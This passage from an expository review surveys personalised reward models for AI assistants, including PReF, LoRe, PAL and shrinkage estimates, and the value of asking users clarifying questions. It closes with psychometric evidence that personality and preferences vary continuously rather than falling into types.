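Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each made 15 choices that the system used to estimate their weights, then compared 15 personalised answers with GPT-4o's ordinary ones. They preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The scoring functions came entirely from simulated users, so it is encouraging that they worked for real people. But the personalised answers were not compared with those of a model tuned to the average user, so some of the improvement might have pleased anyone. Showing volunteers answers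 personalised for someone else would have separated the effect of personalisation from that of general improvement.

On simulated users, PReF beat a single reward model after only five choices from each user. It also did better than prompts that PRISM participants had written to describe what they wanted. With a language model as the judge, PReF's answers beat unpersonalised ones 77% of the time after five choices, compared with 62% for answers based on the prompts.

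However, not every continuous estimate keeps improving with new evidence. Bose and colleagues found that the vectors from variational preference learning hardly changed as users supplied more examples. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, variational preference learning won 80% of comparisons after 10 choices and again after 20, while PReF rose from 83% to 85%. Both teams were promoting rival methods, but their findings agree.

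### People unlike those in the training data

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict a new person's next choice from a few of their earlier ones. The network needs no retraining for each person because transformers can pick up a pattern from examples in their input. When GPT-2, a small language model, was trained on simulated people, it correctly predicted 92.5% of choices for new people similar to those in training but only 69.4% for people with quite different tastes.

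They propose adding response times, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. As response A's lead grows from 3 points to 4, the chance of choosing it barely rises, but in their model of decision-making the expected response time falls by a fifth. The model gives a simple formula:

lead of A over B = ½ × average choice / average response time

where a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1. With response times, accuracy for the people with different tastes rose to 87.5%. In a real dataset, 42 people chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would get one of the two at random. For participants whom the researchers held out of training, response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% when the network had 16 examples.

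Sun and colleagues say that adapting to unfamiliar people from choices alone is fundamentally impossible, but their theorem covers only a simplified, one-layer network. Ordinary logistic regression, which PReF uses to estimate weights, would find the right ones from enough varied choices if the scoring functions and the Bradley-Terry formula were correct. The guarantee for response times also requires averaging over many people who share the same reward, so in theory the method adapts to a new type rather than to a single individual. The time someone takes to choose between two chatbot answers also depends on the length of the answers, the person's reading speed and any interruptions. Sun and colleagues accept that response times may be hard to measure reliably.

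### How much each person has to supply

The standard objection to individual estimates, that they need too much data, is strong when developers train a whole reward model for each person. That approach took about 25 times as much data as PReF to perform equally well. The objection is much weaker for a low-rank model, which has perhaps six weights to estimate per person. Developers can also reduce the effect of noise through shrinkage, which pulls an estimate towards the group average when the person has supplied little data.

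But the shared functions still require data. PReF needs several people to judge the same pairs of responses, and most datasets, including PRISM, lack such judgements. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had to supplement PRISM with judgements by language models playing its participants. Users may also dislike answering a questionnaire before they can get help. Kim and Kim acknowledge that asking for comparisons can be burdensome, and suggest learning from ordinary conversation instead.

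### Numbers that users can't read

A user can more easily object to the label "probably under 18" than to a weight of 1.5 on function 4. The functions have no labels, and Shenfeld and colleagues point out that the weights and functions also aren't unique. For example, a system could replace brevity and warmth with "brevity plus warmth" and "brevity minus warmth". Chloe's weights would change from 1 and 2 to 1.5 and −0.5, but every response would get the same score. So no one can tell whether 1.5 is right for Chloe without knowing what the functions measure.

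Shenfeld and colleagues showed GPT-4 the responses that scored highest and lowest on each function and asked it to name the function. Its labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely resembled attributes they had built into the simulated users. Functions learned from real people may not have such clear meanings, and a plausible label could mislead users just as the name of a type can.

Developers could let users contest what the system does rather than the numbers behind it. An assistant could show Chloe two answers, mark the one it predicts she would prefer, and let her correct the prediction. This would fix many mistakes about length or tone, but it would help less if she wanted to know whether the system had inferred something sensitive, such as her politics, from her choices on controversial subjects.

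### What the system has to keep

The privacy objection applies much more to some designs than to others. PReF can work with about six numbers per user, whereas the vectors in P-RLHF's Reddit experiment contained about 41,000. The larger vector can hold far more detail unrelated to the quality of an answer.

A user's raw choices may be more revealing than the vector, since each one comes with a prompt. A system using variational preference learning can, in principle, delete the choices once the encoder has produced a vector. LoRe and PReF need the old choices to refit the weights properly, and in-context reward adaptation needs them for every prediction. Adding response times also means recording how long a person hesitated over each answer.

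One possible protection is federated learning, which keeps training data on users' devices and shares only model updates. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) applies it to variational preference learning, with a separate local estimate for each user. This protects users' choices during training, but if the assistant runs on a company's servers, the company still needs some form of the user vector to personalise its answers.

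### Scales learned from other people

Individual estimates still depend partly on other people. Ben, Chloe and Dev each have their own weights, but the system learned from other people to weigh brevity and warmth. If Dev mainly wants jokes and no scoring function measures humour, data from a thousand more of his choices won't help. The system will fit his choices as well as it can using brevity and warmth, and may infer that he likes warmth because the warmer answers happened to be funnier.

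LoRe is even more restrictive, because its weights can't be negative and must add up to one. It couldn't give Dev his weight of −0.5 on brevity, although it could learn another function that rewards detail. Mathematically, this is soft membership, with each scoring function serving as a type. LoRe does avoid rigid categories, as Bose and colleagues say, but every user is still a blend of a few shared patterns. PReF allows negative weights, so it can place users outside those blends, though only along the dimensions its functions measure.

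Shared scales can measure an individual user accurately, just as a bathroom scale can weigh someone correctly without being calibrated on that person. They become a problem when they don't measure what matters about the user. A developer can look for this by checking whether the system's predictions for a user stay poor even as that user supplies more choices.

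## Combining the two, or asking the user instead

A system can start with the average for a new user's type, then adjust that estimate as it learns what the user does. Grundy did a rough version of this in the 1970s, when details from the conversation overrode its stereotypes, and the modern version is a statistical method called shrinkage.

### What a type adds to an individual estimate

Suppose people's liking for long answers follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Each time a user reacts to an answer, the system observes that user's true liking plus random noise with variance 4, so a single observation is mostly noise. The system may also have a type label that shows only which half of the population the user is in. Users in the upper half have an average liking of 0.80 with a variance of 0.36, and users in the lower half have an average of -0.80 with the same variance.

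The table shows the expected squared error of four ways to estimate a user's liking from n observations.

| Estimate | Formula | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type's mean, from the label alone | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| User's own average | 4/n | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Own average, shrunk to the population mean | 4/(n + 4) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
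| Own average, shrunk to the type's mean | 1.45/(0.363n + 4) | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

To shrink towards the population mean, the system multiplies the user's own average by n/(n + 4). To shrink towards the type's mean, it starts at that mean and moves a fraction 0.363n/(0.363n + 4) of the way to the user's own average. If someone in the upper half has four observations that average 2, the first method gives an estimate of 1 and the second gives 0.80 + 0.27 × 1.20, or about 1.12.

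After one observation, the user's own average is eleven times worse than the label, and it takes 12 observations to overtake it. Using both is best at every n. The label turns out to be worth about seven observations however many the system already has: shrinking to the type's mean after n observations is as accurate as shrinking to the population mean after n + 7. That is a lot for a new user and hardly anything for someone with a hundred observations. (These are averages over all users, and shrinkage is less kind to someone far from the mean.)

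The label helps because it is outside information, such as something the user has stated. If the system inferred it from the same n observations, it would add nothing, because the user's average already contains all the information those observations provide about the trait. Treating an inferred label as fact can even make the estimate worse. After one observation, the system would guess the user's half correctly only 65% of the time. If it then used the mean of the guessed half as its estimate, its expected squared error would be 1.07, compared with 1 if it assumed 0 for everybody.

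Types learned from other people's data can still improve an estimate about a user if the population really is clustered, because the population's distribution is also information from outside that user's own data. Mixture-of-normals models in choice research use this information.

Real labels are usually much less informative than the one in the example. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) had three sizes of the Llama language model predict which answers PRISM participants preferred. Adding the participants' demographic details raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points for the smallest model (to 55%) and 1 point for the middle one, but didn't help the largest. The largest model's accuracy rose from 54.4% to 57.8% when the researchers showed it selected examples of each participant's earlier choices.

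### Blends of prototypes

Shrinkage assumes that somebody has already defined the scales and the types. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, learn both from people's choices. They use an old idea from psychology, the ideal point model, in which each user has an ideal response and prefers whichever option is closer to it. In PAL, a user's ideal point is a blend of K prototypes:

ideal point of user u = sum over k of w_uk × p_k

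Here p_k is a prototype shared by all users, and w_uk is user u's weight on it. As in LoRe, the weights are proportions, so this is soft membership. For a new user, the system has to learn only the weights, and until that user has made any choices, it can use the average of other users' weights. The system also learns how to measure distance, so that responses people regard as similar are close together.

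An ideal point also has an advantage over a weighted sum of scores, which can treat shorter as better all the way down to an empty summary. If a user's ideal is about 100 words, an answer of 20 words overshoots it. (This applies to the version of PAL that measures distances. A second version compares directions instead, and lets the ideal depend on the prompt.)

As with all blends, PAL can't match someone like Ana. With professionals and learners as its prototypes, it would predict that she prefers an answer at (1, 1.5) to one at (2, −1), even though (2, −1) is exactly what she likes.

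In the published version of the work, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) report 91.6% accuracy on new users after ten choices from each. That is far above P-RLHF's 55%, but P-RLHF had none of the new users' choices to learn from. The data also had the same two planted camps as the P-RLHF test. With two prototypes, a blend is a single number between "short" and "long", which is enough to describe these users.

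On the original summary judgements, without planted camps, the 2024 version of PAL scored 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten, so modelling differences between users hardly improved its score. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the people who collected it gave workers a strict rubric and kept only those who agreed with the researchers often enough. That is plausible, so the result is weak evidence about how much people differ when nobody has told them what to prefer. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, modelling diverse users could also make predictions worse when each user had supplied too few choices.

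Ryan and colleagues later tested PAL on real users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and on PRISM. It predicted 54% to 61% of choices correctly, while a reward model fine-tuned on the same sources without personalisation got 62% to 69% right. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the unpersonalised model was trained on the unfiltered datasets, which are much larger. But a developer would have that extra data too, and using it to train one good general model can matter more than personalising a worse one.

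### Types of behaviour instead of types of people

Several recent designs keep discrete categories but apply them to something smaller than a person. Wang, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *CURP*, sort each thing a user has done, such as a headline they wrote or a film they tagged. Their system works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each past action into a long list of numbers and cuts the list into four parts.
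2. The system replaces each part with the nearest of 1,000 stored prototypes. The collection of prototypes is called a codebook.
3. One network condenses the codes for all the user's actions into a few vectors that describe stable habits. Another picks out whatever is relevant to the current request.
4. The language model receives both sets of vectors ahead of the prompt.

The result is a user vector, even though every input is discrete. Each action's code has four parts with 1,000 options each, which allows a trillion possible codes. With that many codes, the codebook works more like rounding than like sorting behaviour into a few types. It discards small differences that may be noise.

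The system correctly predicted which tag a user would give a film 62.9% of the time, compared with 34.5% for a language model given no information about the user. Without the rounding step, accuracy was slightly higher, at 63.4%, and most scores on the other tasks also rose a little. Accuracy fell to 53.9% without the stable vectors and to 47.4% without the ones tied to the request. Identifying which parts of a person's past matter for the request therefore contributed far more to accuracy than the discrete codes.

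In return for that small loss, the codes seem to make the system more robust to rewording. Wang and colleagues had a language model reword the histories of 100 users without changing their meaning, and CURP's output changed less than the rival methods' output did. This is useful if the system's estimate of a user's taste shouldn't depend on phrasing. But the researchers acknowledge that discarding the text loses details such as habitual word choice, which matter in a personal writing assistant.

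### Experts that people can name

In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), Wang, Mu and colleagues sorted requests, hoping to get a reward model whose parts people can understand. Their model contains several "experts", each of which scores the response separately, and a router that sets each expert's weight based on the prompt. With ordinary training, the router spread the weight almost evenly and the experts behaved much alike, so nobody could tell what any of them was for.

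The researchers added three penalties to the training. The first makes the router concentrate on a few experts for each prompt, the second makes it use all the experts about equally across prompts, and the third discourages experts from agreeing with each other. They tested this on questions about academic subjects, professional problems, cooking and fiction, without telling the model the categories. On average, 84.8% of the 50 prompts that most activated each expert belonged to that expert's main category, up from 60.8% with ordinary training. Overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%, but it fell by only 1 point on a larger dataset.

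Clearer experts were also easier to recombine. The researchers froze the experts and adjusted only the router, using 50 choices that favoured a quality such as humour or scientific rigour. Averaged over seven qualities, accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1% for the sparse version and by 9.6 points to 53.5% for the ordinary one. This large gain depends on the training data. When both versions had been trained on a different dataset, from LMArena, they were almost equally accurate (79.2% and 78.7%), and an older method with no specialised experts did slightly better than either. In a test with five simulated users, the sparse version reached 94.1% and the ordinary one 92.7%.

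The resulting profile would be hard for a user to interpret. The router's only input is the prompt, so an expert's name describes a kind of question, such as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem", and not what the expert rewards in an answer. When the researchers adapted the model to people who value innovativeness, the expert that gained the most weight was the one for questions with a factual error or an absurd premise. The researchers find such associations plausible, but a user who read that their profile's weight on absurd questions had gone up wouldn't learn much about how the assistant saw them.

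### Several personas for one person

A person may want different things at work and at home, and a single vector can average them into a taste that fits neither. *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each person several personas. The study started with about 291 searches and clicks per user, collected over two weeks on an online platform in South Korea. A language model grouped these into 84 "memories", each describing one intention, and a second model grouped the memories into an average of 4.8 personas. Each persona lists the memories that support it.

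The researchers trained the second model to form groups whose members belong together and to write descriptions that go no further than the evidence. Before training, it summarized seven memories about one user as "practical homemaker and household manager". After training, it summarized five of those memories as "household shopper with frequent Costco use". The later description sticks to what the person did and is much easier to check than the earlier guess about their role in life.

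The personas predicted what users would do the following week at least roughly as well as the far more numerous memories did. The measure was how often the top 100 suggestions included something the user later chose.

| Dataset | Memories per user | Score from memories | Personas per user | Score from personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean platform | 84 | 0.66 | 4.8 | 0.74 |
| Shopping site | 43 | 0.79 | 2.4 | 0.77 |
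| Web searches | 65 | 0.64 | 5.1 | 0.68 |

This solves only half the problem for an AI assistant, which still has to work out which persona applies to a request. The study ranked items for every persona instead of choosing one. The personas also describe a fixed period of two to four weeks, and Choi and colleagues leave open how to merge them with older ones as habits change. But the idea removes the objection that types ignore how a person can be more than one thing, since it can describe someone as both a tennis fan and a bargain hunter without making them 50% of each.

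### Keeping no model and asking instead

If what people want depends so much on the occasion, an assistant could work without a lasting model of the person. It would answer each request, and ask the user when the answer depends on something it doesn't know.

An assistant that asks the user and stores nothing can't leak a profile, rely on an outdated one, or keep someone in the wrong type for months. Asking also helps when a request is on someone else's behalf. A profile might show that the user is a healthy 35-year-old, but if the question is how much paracetamol to give, the patient may be a toddler, so the assistant should ask who it's for.

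An assistant should ask a question when asking leaves the user better off, on average, than guessing. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that a user wants a short answer and a 30% chance that they want a long one. The right length is worth 10 points to the user and the wrong one 4. Guessing "short" yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 on average. Asking first always leads to the right length, so if answering the question takes the user 1 point of effort, asking yields 9 and is the better choice. But suppose the user can fix a wrong guess by replying "longer, please", which takes 2 points of effort. Guessing then yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, which beats asking. If the chance of "short" were 95%, guessing would yield 9.7 and beat asking even without corrections.

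*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that uses this kind of calculation. In planning household tasks, it satisfied users' preferences 13–15% better than a model specially trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked one-fifth as many questions. When corrections were easy, it inferred that asking wasn't always efficient. Corrections are easy for most matters of length and tone, but difficult once the assistant has sent an email or booked a flight.

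### How well models ask

Language models have not been good at this. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on ten sets of problems, ranging from competition mathematics to social situations. It paired 100 simulated people with these problems to create 10,000 scenarios. Each person cared about a few features of the explanation, such as the amount of jargon or emotional support, some more than others. The same person could want technical terms when studying for an exam and plain language in a medical emergency.

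Each model answered under three conditions: with no information about the person, with instructions to find out the person's preferences in a conversation of up to five turns, and with the full list of preferences. The researchers scaled the results so that 0 is the fit of the model's generic answer and 100 is the fit of its answer with the full list.

In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and problem set (29.0%), the answer after the conversation fitted the person worse than the generic answer did, even though the models had explicit instructions to ask questions. The best score in any combination was 40.3, so no model closed even half the gap on any problem set.

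The models typically asked only one or two questions, and those that asked more tended to fit the person better (a correlation of 0.445). However, when the researchers forced models to ask two, four or eight questions, asking more helped with social problems but made the fit worse in mathematics and science.

Adapting also lowered accuracy. The models solved 65.2% of the problems with generic answers, 61.8% when they had the full list of preferences and 60.1% when they had to ask. Two thirds of this loss occurred even when the models asked no questions, and that part affects any personalised assistant, whether it works from types, vectors or questions. The drop was largest in mathematics. Li and colleagues suspect that training on such problems locks models into a few successful ways of reasoning, which break down when a user needs a different explanation.

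The benchmark probably understates what asking can do today. Its models, such as GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4, are now old, and its simulated users gave only the information they were asked for, while a real person might volunteer that they are frightened. Language models also created the simulated users, selected which features mattered to them and graded the answers. Their selections matched the majority view of three human annotators only 61.5% of the time, while guessing would have matched it about 50% of the time.

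### What questions cost

People have limited patience for questions, and an assistant working on several tasks at once can exhaust it quickly. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats the user's attention as a resource shared across tasks. An assistant can search for missing details and save its questions for things only the user knows. While it waits for a reply, it can continue with other work. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) looks at training assistants to ask for no more effort than users choose to give.

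Some questions also fail because, as Li and colleagues note, users often can't say what they need. Someone new to statistics can't tell an assistant whether they would rather have a Bayesian explanation, though they could easily pick the clearer of two paragraphs. A blind user who has to explain at the start of every conversation that they can't see images would reasonably want the assistant to remember, and an assistant that remembers this has a user model.

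Even an assistant that remembers nothing needs some idea of people in general. For a stranger, the 70% in the example above can come only from other users. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes CAPE, a system that first learns from many people's complete preferences which ones go together, then uses each answer from a new user to update its estimate of that user's other preferences. If people who like analogies mostly dislike jargon, a question about analogies also helps predict whether the user wants jargon. The model of these correlations has only about 12,000 parameters, while the rival systems trained by reinforcement learning have 8 billion.

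CAPE is also meant for people the assistant already knows, because a long history of coding questions reveals little about how someone wants to hear about a diagnosis. The best time to ask may therefore be when a familiar user brings a new kind of problem. In that situation, a stored profile makes the assistant look better informed than it is.

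## Do people fall into types? Evidence from psychometrics

Types can be a useful approximation even if people don't naturally fall into them, but they work much better if people do cluster, because few users then lie between clusters and a label describes most of them well. Psychologists have looked for such clusters in personality and mental health since the 1970s, and have mostly found continuous variation.

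### How to test for a taxon

A plot of questionnaire scores often doesn't show whether there is a taxon, a category that exists in the population itself. Two real groups can overlap so much that their combined scores form a single hump. Taxometric analysis therefore examines how several measures of the same characteristic relate to each other. The psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed it to test Meehl's theory that a distinct category of people is vulnerable to schizophrenia.

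One taxometric procedure, MAMBAC (short for "mean above minus below a cut"), needs two measures, such as two anxiety questionnaires. The researcher ranks people on the first measure, cuts the ranking at some point, and compares the average scores on the second measure above and below the cut. Repeating this all along the ranking produces a curve of the differences between the two averages. If there are two groups, the difference is largest where the cut separates them best, whereas on a continuum it is smallest in the middle.

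The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, for two artificial populations. In both, the two measures correlate at 0.5 and the scores form a single hump.

| Position of the cut | Two equal groups | One continuum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below average | 0.72 | 1.21 |
| 1 below | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| At the average | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 1 above | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 2 above | 0.72 | 1.21 |

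Real data are messier. If scores are skewed, the curve tilts, and a continuum can look as though it has a small group at one end. Researchers used to judge the curves by eye, which left a lot of room for wishful thinking. Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions over categories*, describe the solution that Ruscio, Ruscio and Meron introduced in 2007, which is to compare the real data with simulated data. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* is a typical application:

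1. The researchers simulated two populations of 100,000 people each, one with categories and one with a continuum. Both matched the real data in features such as skew and the correlations between measures.
2. They drew 100 random samples from each population, every one as large as the real sample.
3. They ran the same taxometric procedures on the real and simulated data and compared the curves.

An index summarises the comparison:

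index = distance from the continuum's curve / (distance from the continuum's curve + distance from the categories' curve)

If the real curve is 2 units from the continuum's curve and 6 from the categories' curve, the index is 0.25. Researchers treat values below 0.45 as evidence for a continuum, values above 0.55 as evidence for categories, and values in between as ambiguous. When researchers tested the index on artificial data with a known structure, averaging it over several procedures and setting aside the ambiguous cases, it was right 99.4% of the time.

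### Mostly continua

Haslam and colleagues gathered 317 findings from 183 articles that used the index. Of these, 240 favoured a continuum, 53 favoured categories and 24 were ambiguous. The average index was 0.40. They divided the findings into 17 domains, none of which clearly supported categories. Normal personality, anxiety and mood disorders were firmly continuous. A few domains, such as eating disorders and substance use, averaged slightly above 0.5, but their margins of error included 0.5. Mental disorders as a whole were not significantly more categorical than normal differences between people.

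Older studies had given a very different impression. Of the 185 findings that didn't use the index, 107 favoured categories and only 78 a continuum. After controlling for domain, Haslam and colleagues calculate that studies with the index were 4.88 times more likely to find a continuum. (This can't be a ratio of percentages, because the raw figures are 82% and 42%. It seems to refer to odds, which give larger ratios.)

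The contrast between findings with and without a simulated comparison is even sharper for personality alone. By mid-2018, researchers had published 194 taxometric findings about personality. Of the 92 without a simulated comparison, 60 supported types, compared with 4 of the 102 with one. Two of those four concerned homosexuality, which psychologists rarely regard as a personality trait. The other two concerned antisocial personality disorder and schizotypy (traits resembling mild symptoms of schizophrenia), but 29 other findings on the same characteristics contradict them.

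The newer method could miss a very small category, since a sample of ordinary people may contain hardly any of its members, but this can't explain the overall pattern. Haslam and colleagues found that larger samples, which should reveal more rare categories, gave slightly more continuous results, if anything. Studies of mental disorders also gave almost the same average index in clinical samples (0.401), where members of such categories are common, as in community samples (0.410).

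Gender is less clear-cut. Biological sex was a plausible taxon. Results for gender-related characteristics, such as femininity, leaned towards a continuum, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out categories. A real category such as sex needn't divide people into two psychological types.

### Six possible exceptions

Haslam and colleagues also looked for individual psychological characteristics that might be categorical. At least two research groups had to have found a characteristic categorical, and such findings had to outnumber the rest. Six characteristics met both criteria: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder (repeated outbursts of anger), problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and paedophilia.

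The evidence for these categories is thin. Apart from paedophilia, each had only one replication, and the findings on paedophilia favoured a category by four to three. Counting one finding about suicidal thoughts would have removed suicide risk from the list.

The case for autism as a discrete type has since weakened. *Categories or dimensions?*, a review of taxometric studies of autism, ADHD and language disorders, warns that many researchers recruited autistic and non-autistic people separately and then merged them. This can create a gap that doesn't exist in the population, just as someone who measured only basketball players and jockeys might conclude that people fall into two distinct height groups. Haslam and colleagues found that merged samples made little difference across the whole literature, but they may still have affected the results for autism.

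Most of the six categories involve specific behaviours, often resembling addiction. Haslam and colleagues speculate that such categories arise more often through learning, as when a habit reinforces itself, than from a distinct biological cause. An assistant may well need special rules for problem gambling or suicide risk, but none of the six supports sorting people by the kinds of answers they prefer.

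### Myers-Briggs types

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular personality test that draws on the psychologist Carl Jung's theory, sorts people into 16 types by combining four either/or preferences, such as introversion or extraversion. In *Reinterpreting the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator from the perspective of the five-factor model* (1989), McCrae and Costa examined data from 468 adults and found no support for distinct types. They found that the test instead measured four fairly independent scales.

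Arnau, Green and colleagues (2003) reached the same conclusion in *Are Jungian Preferences Really Categorical?* They applied two taxometric procedures to three Jungian questionnaires, including the Myers-Briggs test, and found no taxon in any of them. The study predates the index, and the older methods tended to find types that weren't there, so its result is more convincing.

Treating these scales as types makes people's results unstable. Suppose each scale follows a bell curve and people's scores on two sittings have a correlation of 0.8, which is quite good for a questionnaire. About 20% of people will switch sides of the middle on any one scale, because so many score close to it. With four independent scales, 60% will change type, though their scores may hardly have moved.

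Ferretti, Greenberg and Nnaemeka found that continuous scores on a Jungian test predicted life outcomes substantially better than the test's either/or categories did.

### Four clusters in 1.5 million people

The best evidence for personality types comes from a 2018 study by a team at Northwestern University, which had data from more than 1.5 million people. They had answered online questionnaires about the "Big Five" traits: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Ones and Wiernik, in *On “New” Personality Types*, explain the method. The team fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a population as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds of people. The usual criteria suggested 13 clusters. Knowing that such methods produce spurious clusters, the team compared each one with randomised data in which the five traits were unrelated. Only four clusters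 were significantly denser than chance would predict:

- **Average** people are within one standard deviation of the mean on all five traits.
- **Role models** are low in neuroticism and high in the other four.
- **Reserved** people are low in neuroticism and openness.
- **Self-centred** people are high in extraversion and low in agreeableness, openness and conscientiousness.

Two of the clusters were fairly consistent across all four of the team's data sets, and the other two appeared in three.

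Ones and Wiernik accept that some combinations of traits are more common than others, but deny that this makes them types. The clusters overlap heavily, and they prefer another critic's description, "lumps in the batter". Correlation between traits is enough to make some combinations more common, even without distinct groups of people. If two traits follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.3, about 30% of people will be above average on both, while only 20% will be above average on the first and below average on the second.

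The four clusters also leave most people out. According to the commentary *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types* (Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues, 2020), Freudenstein and colleagues (2019) reanalysed one of the data sets and could place only 42% of respondents in any cluster. Even the "average" type is less inclusive than it sounds, because if the traits were independent, only about 15% of people would be within one standard deviation of the mean on all five. Ones and Wiernik say that most people belong to the average cluster, which is hard to reconcile with the reanalysis.

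Ulm University's *New “Matters Arising” in Nature Human Behaviour* summarises the reanalysis as a call for practitioners to keep using scales. In *Reply to: Four personality types may be neither robust nor exhaustive* (2019), the Northwestern team stood by their findings and pointed out that their critics had also found "four meaningful types", but they shared the concern about using the types too early to assess people. So the two sides disagreed more about what the clusters mean than about how to assess people.

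Other studies have found different numbers of types. *Personality types revisited* reviews studies with more than 1,000 participants, which found three, four or five. Two of the Northwestern team's four profiles hadn't appeared in earlier work. *Identifying HEXACO personality types*, using a six-trait model, found five types, each with about 20% of the sample. In earlier research, groups had ranged from 6% to 40%, and the study suggests that different statistical methods may explain the difference. If the method determines how large the groups are, the groups probably aren't natural ones.

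A weaker claim may still be true. *Person, Population, Mechanism. A Rejoinder to Critics* quotes the psychologists Bergman and Magnusson, who argued that although people can differ in endless ways, a small number of patterns will often be more common than others. This could well be true of assistants' users, and a developer could use the common patterns as starting points for new users. But the claim gives no reason to expect clear boundaries between the patterns.

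### How skewed data create types

A mixture model can find types in a population that has none. Suppose 1,000 users differ only in how long they like answers to be, which varies continuously. The average preference is one page, and the number of users falls steadily as the preferred length increases, so most want less than a page and a few want several.

A single bell curve fits these users badly. With the same average and spread as the data, it implies that 16% of them want answers shorter than zero pages. Two bell curves fit much better. One can cover the 78% of users who want up to a page and a half, centred on 0.57 pages, and the other the remaining 22%, centred on 2.5 pages. Adding the second curve improves the log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, by at least 160 points. The Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for choosing the number of clusters, requires only about 10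 points to justify a second curve. The software therefore reports two types, and somebody names them "skimmers" and "readers".

More data makes this problem worse. With a million users instead of a thousand, the improvement in fit would be a thousand times greater, but the rule would require only twice as many points. A huge sample can show beyond doubt that a population doesn't follow a single bell curve, but this doesn't show that the population is made up of types, because a skewed continuum wouldn't follow one either.

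Katahira and colleagues showed that this could have affected the Northwestern study. They simulated people on two traits, with a skewed distribution that had one peak and no clusters. The best mixture model had seven components, and three of them passed the Northwestern team's test for meaningful clusters. That test compares the data with data in which the traits are unrelated, so skewed traits that depend on each other can pass it even when there are no clusters. The three "meaningful" clusters contained 45.5% of the simulated people, close to the 42% in the reanalysis of real data.

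The Big Five scores in the Northwestern study were skewed too, possibly because questionnaires offer a limited range of answers. Katahira and colleagues didn't measure how much the skew influenced the four types, and they consider it an open question whether personality is categorical, continuous or something in between. Taxometric research points much more clearly to continua, but it mostly tests one trait at a time, so it provides less evidence about clusters defined by combinations of traits.

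A developer who infers the number of types in a mixture reward model from the data could run into the same problem. A useful check would be to simulate users who differ only by degree, with tastes as skewed as those in the real data, and count the types the procedure finds.

### What splitting a scale costs

If a trait is continuous and someone has already measured it, turning the scores into two types throws information away. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, explain how much. For scores that follow a bell curve,

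correlation after the split = correlation before × h / √(pq)

where p and q are the shares of people above and below the cut, and h is the height of the bell curve at that point. For a cut in the middle, the multiplier is 0.399 / 0.5, or about 0.80. A correlation of 0.40 drops to 0.32, and the share of variance explained falls by 36%. In a typical significance test, this has about the same effect as discarding 36% of the participants. Cuts further from the middle cost more. Separating the top 10% from everyone else multiplies the correlation by only 0.58.

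The loss shrinks quickly with more groups. On a single scale, three well-placed groups keep 90% of the correlation and five keep 96%. The Myers-Briggs test has 16 types, but it splits each of its four scales only in two, so each scale still loses 20% of its correlation.

Splitting two related scales into high and low groups can also make an irrelevant one seem important. MacCallum and colleagues constructed data on 100 people in which one trait predicted the outcome and a second, correlated with the first, added nothing. After they split both traits in the middle, the second appeared to have a significant effect. This happened because people labelled "high" on the first trait still differed in their scores on it, and those who were also high on the second tended to score higher. Similarly, if older users tended to be more expert, a developer who split users into experts and novices might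 wrongly conclude that age affects how much detail they want.

*The median split* (2015) argues that splitting scales at the median is perfectly acceptable when the predictors are uncorrelated. That condition prevents the false second effect, but splitting still weakens a predictor's correlation with the outcome by 20%.

Small tests can miss the information lost by splitting a scale into types. When MacCallum and colleagues simulated samples of 50 people with a true correlation of 0.30, splitting the scale increased the measured correlation in 24% of samples by chance. With a true correlation of 0.10, it did so in 41%. A developer who tests types against continuous scores on a few dozen users could easily pick the worse option.

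### From personality to preferences about answers

This evidence applies only indirectly to AI assistants, because a preference about answers isn't a personality trait. Some preferences depend on discrete circumstances, such as the tools people have or the conventions they follow. Someone whose project is written in Python wants code in Python, and a cook with no scales wants cups instead of grams. Personality studies reveal little about such preferences.

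But discrete preferences don't necessarily predict one another. Knowing that someone programs in Python doesn't help much in guessing how they measure flour. An assistant can store each preference separately, as a list of remembered facts already does, without assigning the person to an overall type.

Preferences about length, warmth or detail seem more like personality traits, so the evidence for continua probably applies better to them. Developers could test this directly by, for example, asking 1,000 people to each compare 60 pairs of answers that differ in length, with 20 pairs each about cooking, work and health. Taxometric analysis needs separate measures of the same preference, and each set of 20 would provide one. A dataset like PRISM has only a handful of choices per person, so its measures would be very noisy.

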